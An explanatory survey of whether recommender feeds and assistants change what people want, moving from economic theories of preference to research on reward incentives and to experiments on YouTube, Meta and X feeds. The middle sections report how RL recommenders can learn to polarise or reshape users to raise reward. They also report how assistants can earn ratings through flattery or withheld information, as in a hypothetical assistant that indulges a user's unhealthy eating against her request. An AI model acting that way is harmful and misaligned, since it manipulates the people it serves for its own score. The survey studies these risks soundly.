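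On this account the pop feed is better for her, because 9 and 6 are now amounts of the same thing. But the theory assumes the missing standard. Stigler and Becker say that their thesis cannot be proved directly and that economists should judge it by how well it explains behaviour. A theory can explain behaviour well without showing that appreciation of jazz and appreciation of pop are worth the same to her. A writer for Mises Daily objects that Stigler and Becker have ruled out changes of taste by definition.

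They also reject Galbraith's account of advertising. In their model, an advertisement gives people knowledge, "whether real or fancied", that makes them think they get more from a product, which has the same effect as a price cut. But an imagined price cut leaves the buyer no better off, so the theory can explain her purchase without showing that it benefits her. They also argue that heroin users who accurately foresaw the consequences are better off than if someone had stopped them. That argument depends on foresight, so it does not apply to a listener who does not know how her feed affects her.

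*Demand*, a survey of research on cultural consumption, discusses Stigler and Becker's theory alongside a related one, *learning by consuming*, in which people discover what they like by trying it. This could explain why the listener's rating of pop rose to 9, because she may always have been someone who would love pop if she heard enough of it. It explains the fall in her rating of jazz less well, since she heard no jazz and learned nothing new about it.

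Samuel Bowles argued more broadly in a 1998 survey that markets and other institutions shape people's values and tastes as well as setting prices, for instance by affecting how people see a situation and whom they learn from. Hoff and Stiglitz (2016), in *Striving for Balance in Economics*, likewise describe an "enculturated actor", whose preferences and perceptions depend on the social settings the person is used to. Bowles and Herbert Gintis had asked in 1993 why society should satisfy the wants that people happen to have when different starting conditions would have produced different ones. Someone who followed this approach would compare the ways of organising music that produced the listener's two sets of ratings, including the effects on other people, rather than treat either set as final. They would also have to state which ethical standard they were using.

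Unlike these accounts, *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) models people who choose their own preferences. They do so by adopting a worldview, which then shapes how they judge their experiences. When they consider a possible future, they give weight λ to their current worldview and 1 − λ to the worldview they would have then. A person with a low λ has what Bernheim and colleagues call a flexible mindset.

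Suppose the listener can decide whether to become a pop fan. Her future self would rate pop 9 and her present self rates it 5, so becoming a pop fan is worth

(1 − λ) × 9 + λ × 5 = 9 − 4λ

Staying with jazz is worth 6, so she will choose to change if λ is below 0.75. Once she is a pop fan, going back is worth 6 − 4λ, which is always less than 9, so she never returns. This suggests testing the platform by whether she would have chosen the change in advance. A fairly rigid listener, with λ at 0.8, would have refused. The test is limited because it assumes that the 9 and the 6 are on the same scale, and because in the example the platform made the choice for her.

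### Sour grapes and other ways of adapting

In a fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used it in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain *adaptive preferences*, which are wants that shrink to fit the available options. These preferences develop without the person choosing or noticing them, and they relieve the strain of wanting something out of reach. Elster distinguished this from *character planning*, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have.

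Adaptive preferences are a problem for anyone who measures success by satisfaction. If people stop wanting what they can't have, taking options away from them appears to do no harm. Amartya Sen raised a similar concern about people in lasting poverty, who may say they are content because they have learned to expect little.

The pop feed changed both of the listener's ratings, and the two changes are of different kinds. The table separates them.

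| Result of a pop-only feed | Jazz | Pop |
|---|---|---|
| Wants shrink | 2 | 5 |
| Wants grow | 6 | 9 |
| Wants shift from one thing to another | 2 | 9 |

If her wants only shrink, she enjoys pop as much as before but no longer misses jazz. A survey would find fewer complaints, although nothing in her life had improved. If her wants only grow, she gains a taste and loses none. Hayek saw education in literature this way, and such a change is hard to object to if she can satisfy the new taste without giving up much. In the original example, she gains a taste for pop and loses her interest in jazz, so someone who praises the gain can overlook the loss. The woman in the holiday case is closer to only gaining a want, though satisfying it would take money she had perhaps meant for a training course.

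Elster suggested that people can often tell adaptation from learning by whether the change in preference reverses. To test the listener, the platform could bring jazz back for a few weeks. If her rating quickly returned to 6, it had probably fallen because she had adapted to the absence of jazz. If she heard plenty of jazz and still rated it 2, her taste had changed more deeply.

The fable only partly fits feeds. The fox can see the grapes and knows he can't reach them. The listener could find jazz with a simple search, so she has little reason to console herself for losing it, but she may stop thinking about it. A platform can therefore narrow what someone wants without making anything unavailable, and the person may never feel the frustration that drives adaptation in Elster's account.

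### When the supplier responds to each person

Much of this also applies to billboards and parents. Advertisers profit from the wants they encourage, and children do not choose the tastes their parents pass on. Parents even watch each child closely, respond to what they see and repeat their efforts for years. So an influence is not objectionable merely because it comes from outside a person or involves close personal attention. Whether the origin of a want affects whose want it is remains a separate philosophical question.

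Parents and platforms also judge success differently. Parents usually hope that a taste will serve the child well in later life, and they may be glad if the child outgrows it. A platform that measures success by viewing time scores higher whenever people come to want more of what it offers. It could raise that score by changing what people want, even if nobody at the company intended to, a possibility that computer scientists have since modelled formally.

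Billboards and feeds can both affect what people want, but a feed can also use each person's response to choose what to show them next. Franklin and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop. Preferences influence behaviour, but behaviour also gives rise to new preferences, and commercial recommenders are designed to influence behaviour.

Hayek argued that no producer can determine what people want, because producers compete and people are also influenced by the example of others. Personalisation also weakens both of these reasons, since one system on a social platform may choose both which sellers a user sees and which friends' posts appear. If it shows the woman mostly resort videos and pictures of friends on beaches, her friends' example will strengthen the sellers' influence. But Hayek's argument is weakened only to the extent that one system controls what a person sees, and she also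 has colleagues, family and other apps, while the operator has rivals.

Small effects can matter when they are repeated. Suppose each week of the pop-only feed moves the listener's ratings a tenth of the remaining distance from 6 and 5 to 2 and 9. After one week she rates jazz 5.6 and pop 5.4, so she still prefers jazz. After two weeks she rates jazz 5.24 and pop 5.76. From then on, a platform that played whatever she preferred would play pop, and her ratings would keep moving toward 2 and 9 without the platform having to override her preference. An operator who looked only at these later weeks would see a feed that always followed her wishes. The rate of one tenth is invented, and only experiments can show whether real feeds change tastes at a similar rate.

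## Why a system trained to satisfy users can gain by changing them

In the jazz and pop example, the platform's score rises by 3 because the listener's tastes change. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that a recommender could learn to cause such changes. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) summarises his concern that the system might choose items for their long-term influence on users as well as for their fit with users' current interests. Changing users can raise the score because some users are easier to satisfy than others, for example when their clicks are easier to predict.

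Suppose a feed shows a user one item a day. On half of all days she clicks only on politics, on the other half only on sport, and nothing in her history indicates which kind of day it is. Whatever the feed shows, it gets a click half the time. If she came to click on sport nine days out of ten, the feed could get a click on 90% of days by always showing sport. It could also reach 90% without changing her, by finding a clue that correctly predicts her interest nine days out of ten. A measure of how well a system predicts clicks does not distinguish better predictions from more predictable users, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Most people would count only better prediction of her existing interests as an improvement in the service.

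### How a system can learn this without a plan

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error. It takes an action, such as playing a song, and receives a number called the *reward*, such as 1 for a click. Training then adjusts the system's *policy*, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, to raise the total reward over some number of steps, called the *horizon*.

Suppose such a system happens to play a lot of pop to some listeners in their first week. If those listeners enjoy their songs more in week five, the system receives more total reward, and training makes it more likely to play pop early to similar listeners. This can happen even if the system has no concept of taste and its engineers don't know that anyone's tastes are changing, because they trained it to get high ratings without specifying how.

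In Kasirzadeh and Evans's causal diagram, a recommendation affects the user's interests, which affect what the user clicks on next, and those clicks determine the recommender's reward. They call it *user tampering* when a recommender learns to manipulate users' preferences, opinions or beliefs because doing so raises its later reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate the route with two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other clicked because his friends were in the photos. The platform's records of the two are identical, but the students will respond differently to an article about federal politics. Their next click therefore depends partly on something the platform hasn't recorded, and Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that engineers cannot easily close this route by redesigning what the system records.

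They also simulated a small feed of political content run by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The algorithm consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations, after which they reliably clicked on content that matched their new views. Kasirzadeh and Evans built a known cause of opinion change on social media into the simulation, so the result shows that a standard algorithm can find this strategy where it works, but not how well the strategy works on real people.

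### A model in which the person can change

The usual mathematical model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and a reward function. Because there is only one reward function, the model cannot represent a person who comes to judge the same event differently. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues extend it to a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, which has five parts:

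- *S* is the set of external states, such as which songs a listener has heard.
- *Θ* is the set of the person's possible *cognitive states*. Each cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the system.
- *T*(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action *a* leads to the next external state s′ and the next cognitive state θ′. Any influence on the person enters the model here.
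- *R*θ(s, a, s′) is the reward function for a person in cognitive state θ. There is one such function for each θ.

Someone now has to decide which θ should judge each step. A recommender trained on clicks settles this by default, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Its objective is the *real-time reward*, one of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare:

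U = the sum, over steps t = 0 to H − 1, of Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here H is the horizon and θₜ is the person's cognitive state at step t.

To say that a system influenced someone, one also needs a comparison. Carroll and colleagues use an *inaction policy*, written π₀ here, which does nothing at every step. The way the person would develop under π₀ is the natural course. A policy π influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the possible courses:

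P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π₀)

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal for it moves the person off the natural course. If even one optimal policy leaves the person on that course, the objective creates no influence incentive, although training might still produce another optimal policy that moves them off it.

The definition does not mention intention. Carroll and colleagues give the extreme example of a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible, whose best policy ignores the user. If its random behaviour happens to change how the user's preferences develop, the objective still creates an influence incentive. Older definitions would treat this change as a side effect, because the system gains nothing from it. Carroll and colleagues include it because successful training produces the change either way. Their term is wider than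 the everyday word "incentive". In the examples that follow, the system also gains from the change itself.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the main example of the 2024 paper, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the system can either show him conspiracy content, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob scores conspiracy content at −100, and the converted Bob scores it at +100. In the table, the original Bob gives +10 to each step in which the system does nothing. This figure comes from a second example in the paper, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

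| Horizon in steps | Always show conspiracies | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted. This would hold even if doing nothing were worth 0, because the two policies would then tie over two steps and conversion would be better over three.

Conversion would still win at horizons of 113 steps or more if the original Bob hated this enough to score it −10,000 rather than −100. A stronger objection delays the conversion without preventing it. Bob could prevent it only by raising his objection as the horizon grew, and Carroll and colleagues note that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response.

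The second example has the same numbers as Bob's, but it describes influence many people would welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but she is glad of it once she has more energy. The mathematics therefore gives no basis for calling one influence worse than the other. An influence incentive is a reason to look at what a system does to people, but we need other grounds to judge that it harms them.

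In a further example, the influence is unwelcome both before and after it occurs. A person in the original state scores inaction 5 and influence 0. In the altered state, the scores are 25 and 20, so the person always prefers inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, doing nothing gives the system a total of 15. Influencing the person twice and then stopping gives it 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the altered person scores both actions higher. Similarly, a platform could raise its satisfaction figures even though its users would at every moment have preferred it to act differently.

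### Why influence pays over a long enough horizon

Carroll and colleagues prove that Bob's case belongs to a general pattern. Their theorem covers models that meet these conditions:

- The model is finite, and each action has only one possible result.
- The person has two possible cognitive states, an original one, θ_before, and an altered one, θ_after.
- The person reaches θ_after only if the system takes a particular influence action, which it is able to reach.
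- The person never returns to θ_before.

Let r(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from external state s and cognitive state θ. The process starts in state s₀, and s* is the state immediately after the influence action. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r(π, s*, θ_after) − max r(π′, s₀, θ_before) > ε

where the maximum covers every policy π′ that never alters the person. Then the real-time reward creates an influence incentive at all sufficiently long horizons.

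If the system can get more reward per step on average from the altered person than it could ever get from the original one, altering the person eventually increases its total reward. The proof relies on the loss from influencing the person occurring only once, while the advantage keeps accumulating. Over a long enough horizon, the accumulated advantage exceeds the loss, however large it is.

Bob's example does not quite meet the conditions, because he recovers whenever the system does nothing. It would meet them if he never recovered. Converting him would then lose the system 110 points at the first step, where it would get −100 instead of 10, and gain it 90 points at each later step. Two later steps would be needed to make up for the loss, which, with the first step, gives the three steps in the table.

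The theorem does not establish how long a "sufficiently long" horizon is for a real person. If changing a user is hard and yields only slightly more reward per step, the horizon might have to be longer than any platform uses. The theorem also describes the best policy, which training may not find.

### Why a short horizon is no cure

Making systems plan less far ahead, as the theorem might suggest, can fail. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait earns a high reward immediately but leaves the user disillusioned with the feed, so later recommendations earn less.

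Suppose, with invented numbers, that showing a trusting user ordinary news earns a system a reward of 5 and showing clickbait earns 8, but clickbait leaves the user disillusioned, after which news earns only 1. A system that plans one step ahead shows clickbait. Over two steps, starting with clickbait earns at most 8 + 1 = 9, assuming the disillusioned user likes further clickbait no better than news. Showing news twice earns 10, and showing news and then clickbait earns 13, so a system that plans two steps ahead starts with news. But if it makes a new two-step plan after every item, it will keep showing news and putting off the clickbait.

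In this case a longer horizon protects the user, because the system then accounts for the later loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But the same change can make other kinds of influence possible or rewarding for the system. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical feed that stops showing clickbait when its horizon grows, then learns to make its users addicted.

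As the horizon lengthens, the incentive to influence the user can also reverse more than once. In one model, influence is impossible at a horizon of one step. It lowers the system's total score at two to five steps and raises it at six to fifteen. At sixteen it no longer raises the total, because the altered person's scores decline over time. A developer therefore could not make this system safe just by lengthening or shortening its horizon a little.

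### How a short-sighted system can act far-sighted

Developers may also misjudge how far ahead their system effectively plans. In 2016, YouTube ranked videos by the viewing time it predicted for the user's whole session. The length of a session depends partly on what the system recommends next. Each time engineers retrain the system on sessions that its latest version produced, its predictions reflect more of the effect of its own later choices, even though picking the video with the highest prediction looks like a one-step decision.

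Carroll and colleagues show that this kind of repeated retraining amounts to a standard reinforcement-learning procedure, which reaches the best long-run policy if its predictions are accurate enough. They add that accurate predictions are hard to get, that users and content keep changing, and that filtering and re-ranking lists may weaken the effect.

Krueger and colleagues studied another way long-term effects can enter training. They call an incentive *hidden* if a system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. For example, a news feed might gain by changing its readers, but if it learns only from the next click, that gain does not affect its training. The incentive still exists, and a change in the training method could reveal it.

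Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game. At each step the system either cooperates or defects. If it cooperates, it loses half a point immediately but gains a full point at the next step. A system that learns only from its immediate reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. They then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from immediate reward, but copies that had cooperated earlier had higher scores when the replacement took place. Cooperation often spread in large populations.

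Q-learning sometimes failed the test even without a population. In three of five runs, the system kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, although it was supposed to ignore the future. It usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it had mostly cooperated the time before as well. As a result, it credited the present action with the point that the previous one had earned.

Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news feed, where putting an article at the top always increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers return more often if they like what they see there. Population-based training made the feed better at predicting clicks, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further than ordinary training did. Only the difference between the two methods is informative, because the researchers built some change into the simulation. The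 extra change appeared only when the system predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly. At lower accuracy, population-based training changed readers less than ordinary training did.

The researchers also tried rotating the systems among separate copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. This remedy largely worked in the games but failed in the news feed.

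A company's product tests could reveal a hidden incentive in the same way. Suppose its engineers train several versions of a feed to predict only the next click, run them for months and keep the one that retains the most users. If one version happens to form habits in its users, it has a good chance of being kept, even though its training never rewarded habit formation.

### A simulation of shifting preferences

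In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how far a recommender moved simulated users from their original preferences, and tried to reduce the effect. Each user's preference is represented as an angle, which starts near 130 degrees. Users choose less randomly when their preferences are around 80 or 270 degrees, so a feed can get more engagement by moving them there. The simulated users adapt their preferences partly to what they expect the feed to offer, following the theory of chosen preferences by Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues.

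An item's value depends on how well it matches a user's preferences, so the researchers could value the same chosen items by three standards. The first was the preferences users had when they chose, which had developed under the policy. The second was their initial preferences. The third was the preferences they would have developed with a feed that picked items at random, which approximated having no recommender.

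The shift is measured as the value judged by users' current preferences minus the value judged by one of the other two standards. A large gap means users now enjoy things they would not otherwise have valued. To penalise this, the researchers changed the training objective from the value judged by current preferences alone to the equally weighted sum of all three values.

They trained policies with and without the penalty. Some planned over a long horizon, and others were *myopic*, meaning they optimized only for the present step.

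| Policy | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon policy scored highest when judged by the preferences it had induced, at 7.49. The same items scored slightly below zero when judged by the users' initial preferences. The myopic policy shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less strongly.

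With the penalty, the long-horizon policy's value judged by users' initial preferences rose to 6.21. Judged by their current preferences, it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, but a platform that depends on engagement might not accept it. The improvement by the other two standards is not surprising, because the policy was now trained to meet them. As a further check, plots of the simulated users' preferences show that they stayed closer to their initial state and to the course they take under a random feed.

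A real platform can't observe preferences directly. The researchers therefore generated 10,000 histories of what simulated users saw and chose, and used most of them to train a model that infers preferences from choices. They then trained new policies on users simulated by that model. On the original simulated users, the long-horizon policy scored 6.40 by current preferences and −1.24 by initial ones without the penalty, and 5.48 and 5.61 with it, so the method still worked with inferred preferences. But the model overestimated the score of one of the unpenalised policies by initial preferences, at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. The model also needed an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

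All the users in this study were simulated, and the researchers chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive to change them. The figures therefore don't measure how strongly real feeds change real people. Carroll and colleagues expect real preferences to change in more complex ways, for example through beliefs about the world. The penalty also applies to some welcome changes. If a user learned to love a difficult kind of music that a random feed would never have led her to, the penalised objective would give the policy a lower score for that change.

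### Assistants trained on people's feedback

The same problem can arise with assistants, since their training favours responses that people rate highly. A response can get a high rating because it is better or because it influences the person rating it. Carroll and colleagues mention flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information as ways to get higher ratings. They consider this account consistent with the sycophancy that researchers have documented in language models, such as agreeing with users to please them. Since a single response can flatter, this influence is more like clickbait than Bob's conversion, and a shorter horizon would not remove it.

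Since the raters are usually not the assistant's later users, this training mainly rewards influence on a rater at the moment of judging. If developers trained an assistant on its own users' satisfaction over many conversations, the training could also reward lasting influence on those users. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. In training, the assistant has learned that soothing users' worries about their health satisfies them more than constantly encouraging good habits. So it soothes Alice's worries and supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied.

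A travel assistant trained on long-term satisfaction could gain from making its users keener on whatever it can easily book. In the holiday case, the feed shaped the wish and the assistant only carried it out, but this assistant could do both. Alice's story is a thought experiment, however, and does not show how easily training would produce such an assistant.

### Whether deployed systems act on the incentive

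One objection with some force is that real feeds do not plan far enough ahead for any of this to matter. X's published formula, for instance, scores each post by the actions a user is likely to take on it. An effect that takes weeks to appear is also hard to learn from, because many other things affect a user's clicks in the meantime. Krueger and colleagues accept that a system may fail to pursue an incentive that training has revealed to it, because the task is too difficult or because other ways of raising its score work better.

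However, Kasirzadeh and Evans report that large platforms, including Facebook, have begun to use reinforcement learning for recommendations. Retraining a system and selecting its successful versions can also introduce long-term effects, even when no one designed the system to plan. Carroll and colleagues (2024) leave open whether recommenders now in use have learned harmful long-term strategies. The theory gives good reason not to assume that a feed is neutral toward its users' preferences, but it does not predict how much a given feed will change them.

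Another objection is that people's preferences are too stable for a feed to change. If no policy could alter a person's cognitive state, a system would have no incentive to influence it. If the state changed slowly, the incentive would remain, but only over a longer horizon. But cognitive states in this model also include beliefs and moods, which can change while a person's deeper values stay the same. This makes influence more plausible but less alarming. Depending on how developers measure rewards, someone who no longer wants breakfast because she has just eaten could count as having changed. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such cases should count, but they think it would be very hard to separate preferences from everything else that affects people's judgements.

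A system can also raise its score by changing who uses it, even if each user's preferences stay the same. Suppose half of a platform's users rate it 9 and the other half rate it 3, for an average of 6. If the dissatisfied half leaves, the average rises to 9, though no one likes the platform more. In the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, the audience typically shrank to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps.

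The baseline is also hard to define, because it is unclear what a feed that does nothing would show. It might be an empty page, the newest posts or a random selection. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the baseline, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The choice can produce odd results. Suppose the baseline for a music service is to play pop, and a listener would lose her taste for jazz as a result. A jazz feed that left her ratings unchanged would then count as influencing her. Carroll and colleagues reply that an approximate baseline is still useful for analysis, and that developers should be especially careful about influence where a baseline is hard to define.

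This difficulty affects the definition of "influence" more than the underlying problem. The theorem's proof compares the total reward from policies that alter the person with the total from policies that do not. A system trained to maximise that total will favour whichever policies yield more, regardless of what its developers count as doing nothing. The penalty in the 2022 simulation, however, depends on the baseline, so a platform that adopted such a penalty would also be deciding which changes in its users to treat as safe.

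## What experiments show about feeds changing what people want

A feed can gain by changing its users only if it is able to change them, and only experiments can show how far real feeds do so. Researchers have measured four outcomes, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another:

- *Exposure* is what the feed shows a person.
- *Consumption* is what the person does in response, such as watching, liking, following an account or staying longer.
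- *Beliefs and feelings* are what the person thinks or feels while using the feed or soon afterwards, including how much they say they enjoyed an item.
- *Lasting wants* are what the person still wants once the feed is gone.

In the holiday case, the extra resort videos are exposure, and the evenings the woman spends watching them are consumption. She may also come to believe that resorts are relaxing. Her wish for the holiday is a lasting want only if it would persist after some time without the feed. A passing wish matters too, since an assistant can book a trip in minutes. But while the feed is running, it is hard to tell whether a person has changed or is responding to a change in what the feed shows.

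What a feed shows can change without any change in what people want. *Big Tech Knows What Your Kids Want*, an opinion column in Entrepreneur, describes a 2025 study in which researchers created accounts that behaved like young users on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. All three platforms changed their recommendations after a single session. This shows how fast feeds respond, but not whether they change what people want, because the accounts only simulated users.

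### A design that would isolate lasting wants

Suppose researchers wanted to know whether resort videos create a lasting want for resort holidays. They could proceed in five steps:

1. Offer everyone the same choice outside the platform, with something at stake, such as a travel voucher for either a resort or a campsite.
2. Assign people at random to a feed with many resort videos or to an ordinary one, and leave them on it for months.
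3. Take both feeds away, or replace them with identical new ones that have no record of past behaviour and no followed accounts.
4. Offer the choice again immediately, and once more a few months later.
5. Ask what people have learned about prices and places, because new information can change a choice without changing a taste.

The table gives invented results.

| Share choosing the resort | Resort-heavy feed | Ordinary feed | Difference |
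|---|---|---|---|
| Before the feeds | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| On the last day | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| Three months later | 36% | 30% | 6 points |

Here the resort-heavy feed raised demand by 15 points. After the feed ended, 9 of those points faded and the other 6 lasted.

The researchers have to clear the accounts and the records because an effect can persist in them rather than in the person. Someone's account may still follow pages that the feed suggested, or the recommender may still choose content using data from the experiment. Either could keep consumption high even if the person's wants had returned to what they were before.

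In their 2022 simulation paper, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Several of the studies below use parts of the design, but none uses all of it.

### Direct tests of taste

In an early test, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius and colleagues ran three laboratory experiments in which they altered the ratings a recommender displayed, then asked people how much they liked the items. In two of the experiments, people rated television programmes right after watching them. The displayed rating acted as an *anchor*, pulling people's own ratings toward it. They found that the effect was linear, so a larger distortion moved people's ratings proportionally more.

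Anchoring can also make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would have rated a programme 6, but the system displays a prediction of 8 and she then rates it 7. The prediction appears to be off by 1 point when it was off by 2. A platform that treats her 7 as evidence of her taste is partly measuring the effect of its own prediction.

Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, tested the same idea with music. Thirty people sorted songs into ones they liked and ones they disliked, then used three recommenders that were right 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the time. Before each ten-second excerpt, the recommender predicted whether the listener would like or dislike the song, and afterwards the listener rated it from 1 to 9. A prediction of "dislike" lowered ratings of liked songs by 0.78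 points, and a prediction of "like" raised ratings of disliked songs by 0.55.

Listeners trusted the most accurate system most, and they could tell the systems apart within ten songs. The evidence that trust made the predictions more influential is mixed. The main analysis found no such effect. A comparison of ratings of the same songs under different systems found that a "dislike" prediction from the 80 per cent system lowered ratings by about a quarter of a point more than one from the 20 per cent system, but found no difference for "like" predictions.

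Both experiments measured feelings within a single session, so they don't show whether someone would avoid a song a month later because a recommender had predicted that they would dislike it. Some participants may have enjoyed the item less, while others may only have adjusted the number they reported. The experiments also tested a label attached to an item, whereas a feed mainly works by choosing which items people encounter and how often.

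Studies of what people consume over longer periods give conflicting results. The literature review in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports that recommenders can lead individuals to explore more while concentrating overall demand on fewer items, but that some studies found recommenders made people's listening less varied over time. Even if consumption clearly narrowed, that would not show that people's tastes had changed, since a listener may play what the app offers because it is convenient.

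### Political attitudes on Meta's platforms and YouTube

Several large experiments have measured political attitudes, which are different from tastes, and they provide some of the most careful evidence on whether a feed changes what its users think.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

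Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. They built a site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. In the three main experiments, people saw an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each next video from four recommendations. Two of the four shared the previous video's political slant for some participants, and three did for the rest. People watched up to five videos, which took 23 minutes on average.

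The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The liberal share of chosen videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Random clicking would have produced a shift of about 12 points toward the slanted side, so the change in supply is enough to explain these shifts. People's own preferences also affected their choices, since with either set of recommendations, both groups chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than they would have by clicking at random.

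Attitudes moved very little, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Liu and colleagues measured attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1, and their main experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16 per cent of people moved one step on every five-point question. In one of the minimum-wage experiments, slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

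The experiments could detect persuasion. When Liu and colleagues varied the political side of the opening video shown to moderates, attitudes shifted by two or three times the smallest algorithmic effect they could reliably detect. In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose their videos and watched sequences that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. Liu and colleagues report no substantial effect on attitudes there either.

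These results count against the idea that YouTube's recommendations quickly radicalise most viewers. But Liu and colleagues caution that they did not test exposure over months or years, or effects on small vulnerable groups. They also studied two well-known political issues, and they suggest that opinions on less prominent subjects may be easier to change. A first thought about a resort holiday could be one of these, but the study did not test this.

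### Hostile posts on X

Changing the tone of a feed had a clearer effect than changing its political balance. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party, and software moved these posts up or down in each user's feed in real time.

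Participants then rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). On average, people with less hostile feeds became 2 points warmer and people with more hostile feeds became 2 points cooler, according to Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works. The software reordered posts without removing any, and the researchers say that users could hardly notice the change.

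Two points on a 100-point scale is a small effect, but it came from reordering posts for ten days on a platform people already used. The result shows that ranking alone can alter feelings, though it leaves open whether the change would last after the reranking stopped.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested the ranking that X itself used in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Because participants had started on different feeds, the study was in effect two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and the other on switching it off.

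The table gives the differences in percentage points between people who switched and those who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
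| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the "switched on" column are statistically significant, and none in the "switched off" column are. Sample size does not explain the contrast, because the switching-off experiment was the larger one, with 3,759 people compared with 1,206.

Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle to about the 55th percentile. Party loyalty and feelings toward the two parties did not change detectably. Democrats' opinions hardly moved, so the effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, though the sample is too small to be sure.

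#### Whether new follows explain the difference

The ranked feed showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many from news organisations. People who switched it on also began to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues argue that these new follows explain why switching the ranked feed off had no comparable effect. People who followed an activist they found through the ranked feed still see that activist's posts in the chronological one.

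They checked this by looking at the chronological feed that each person saw or would have seen. Among people who had switched the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher, a rise of 60 per cent. In the other experiment, people who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same kinds of accounts.

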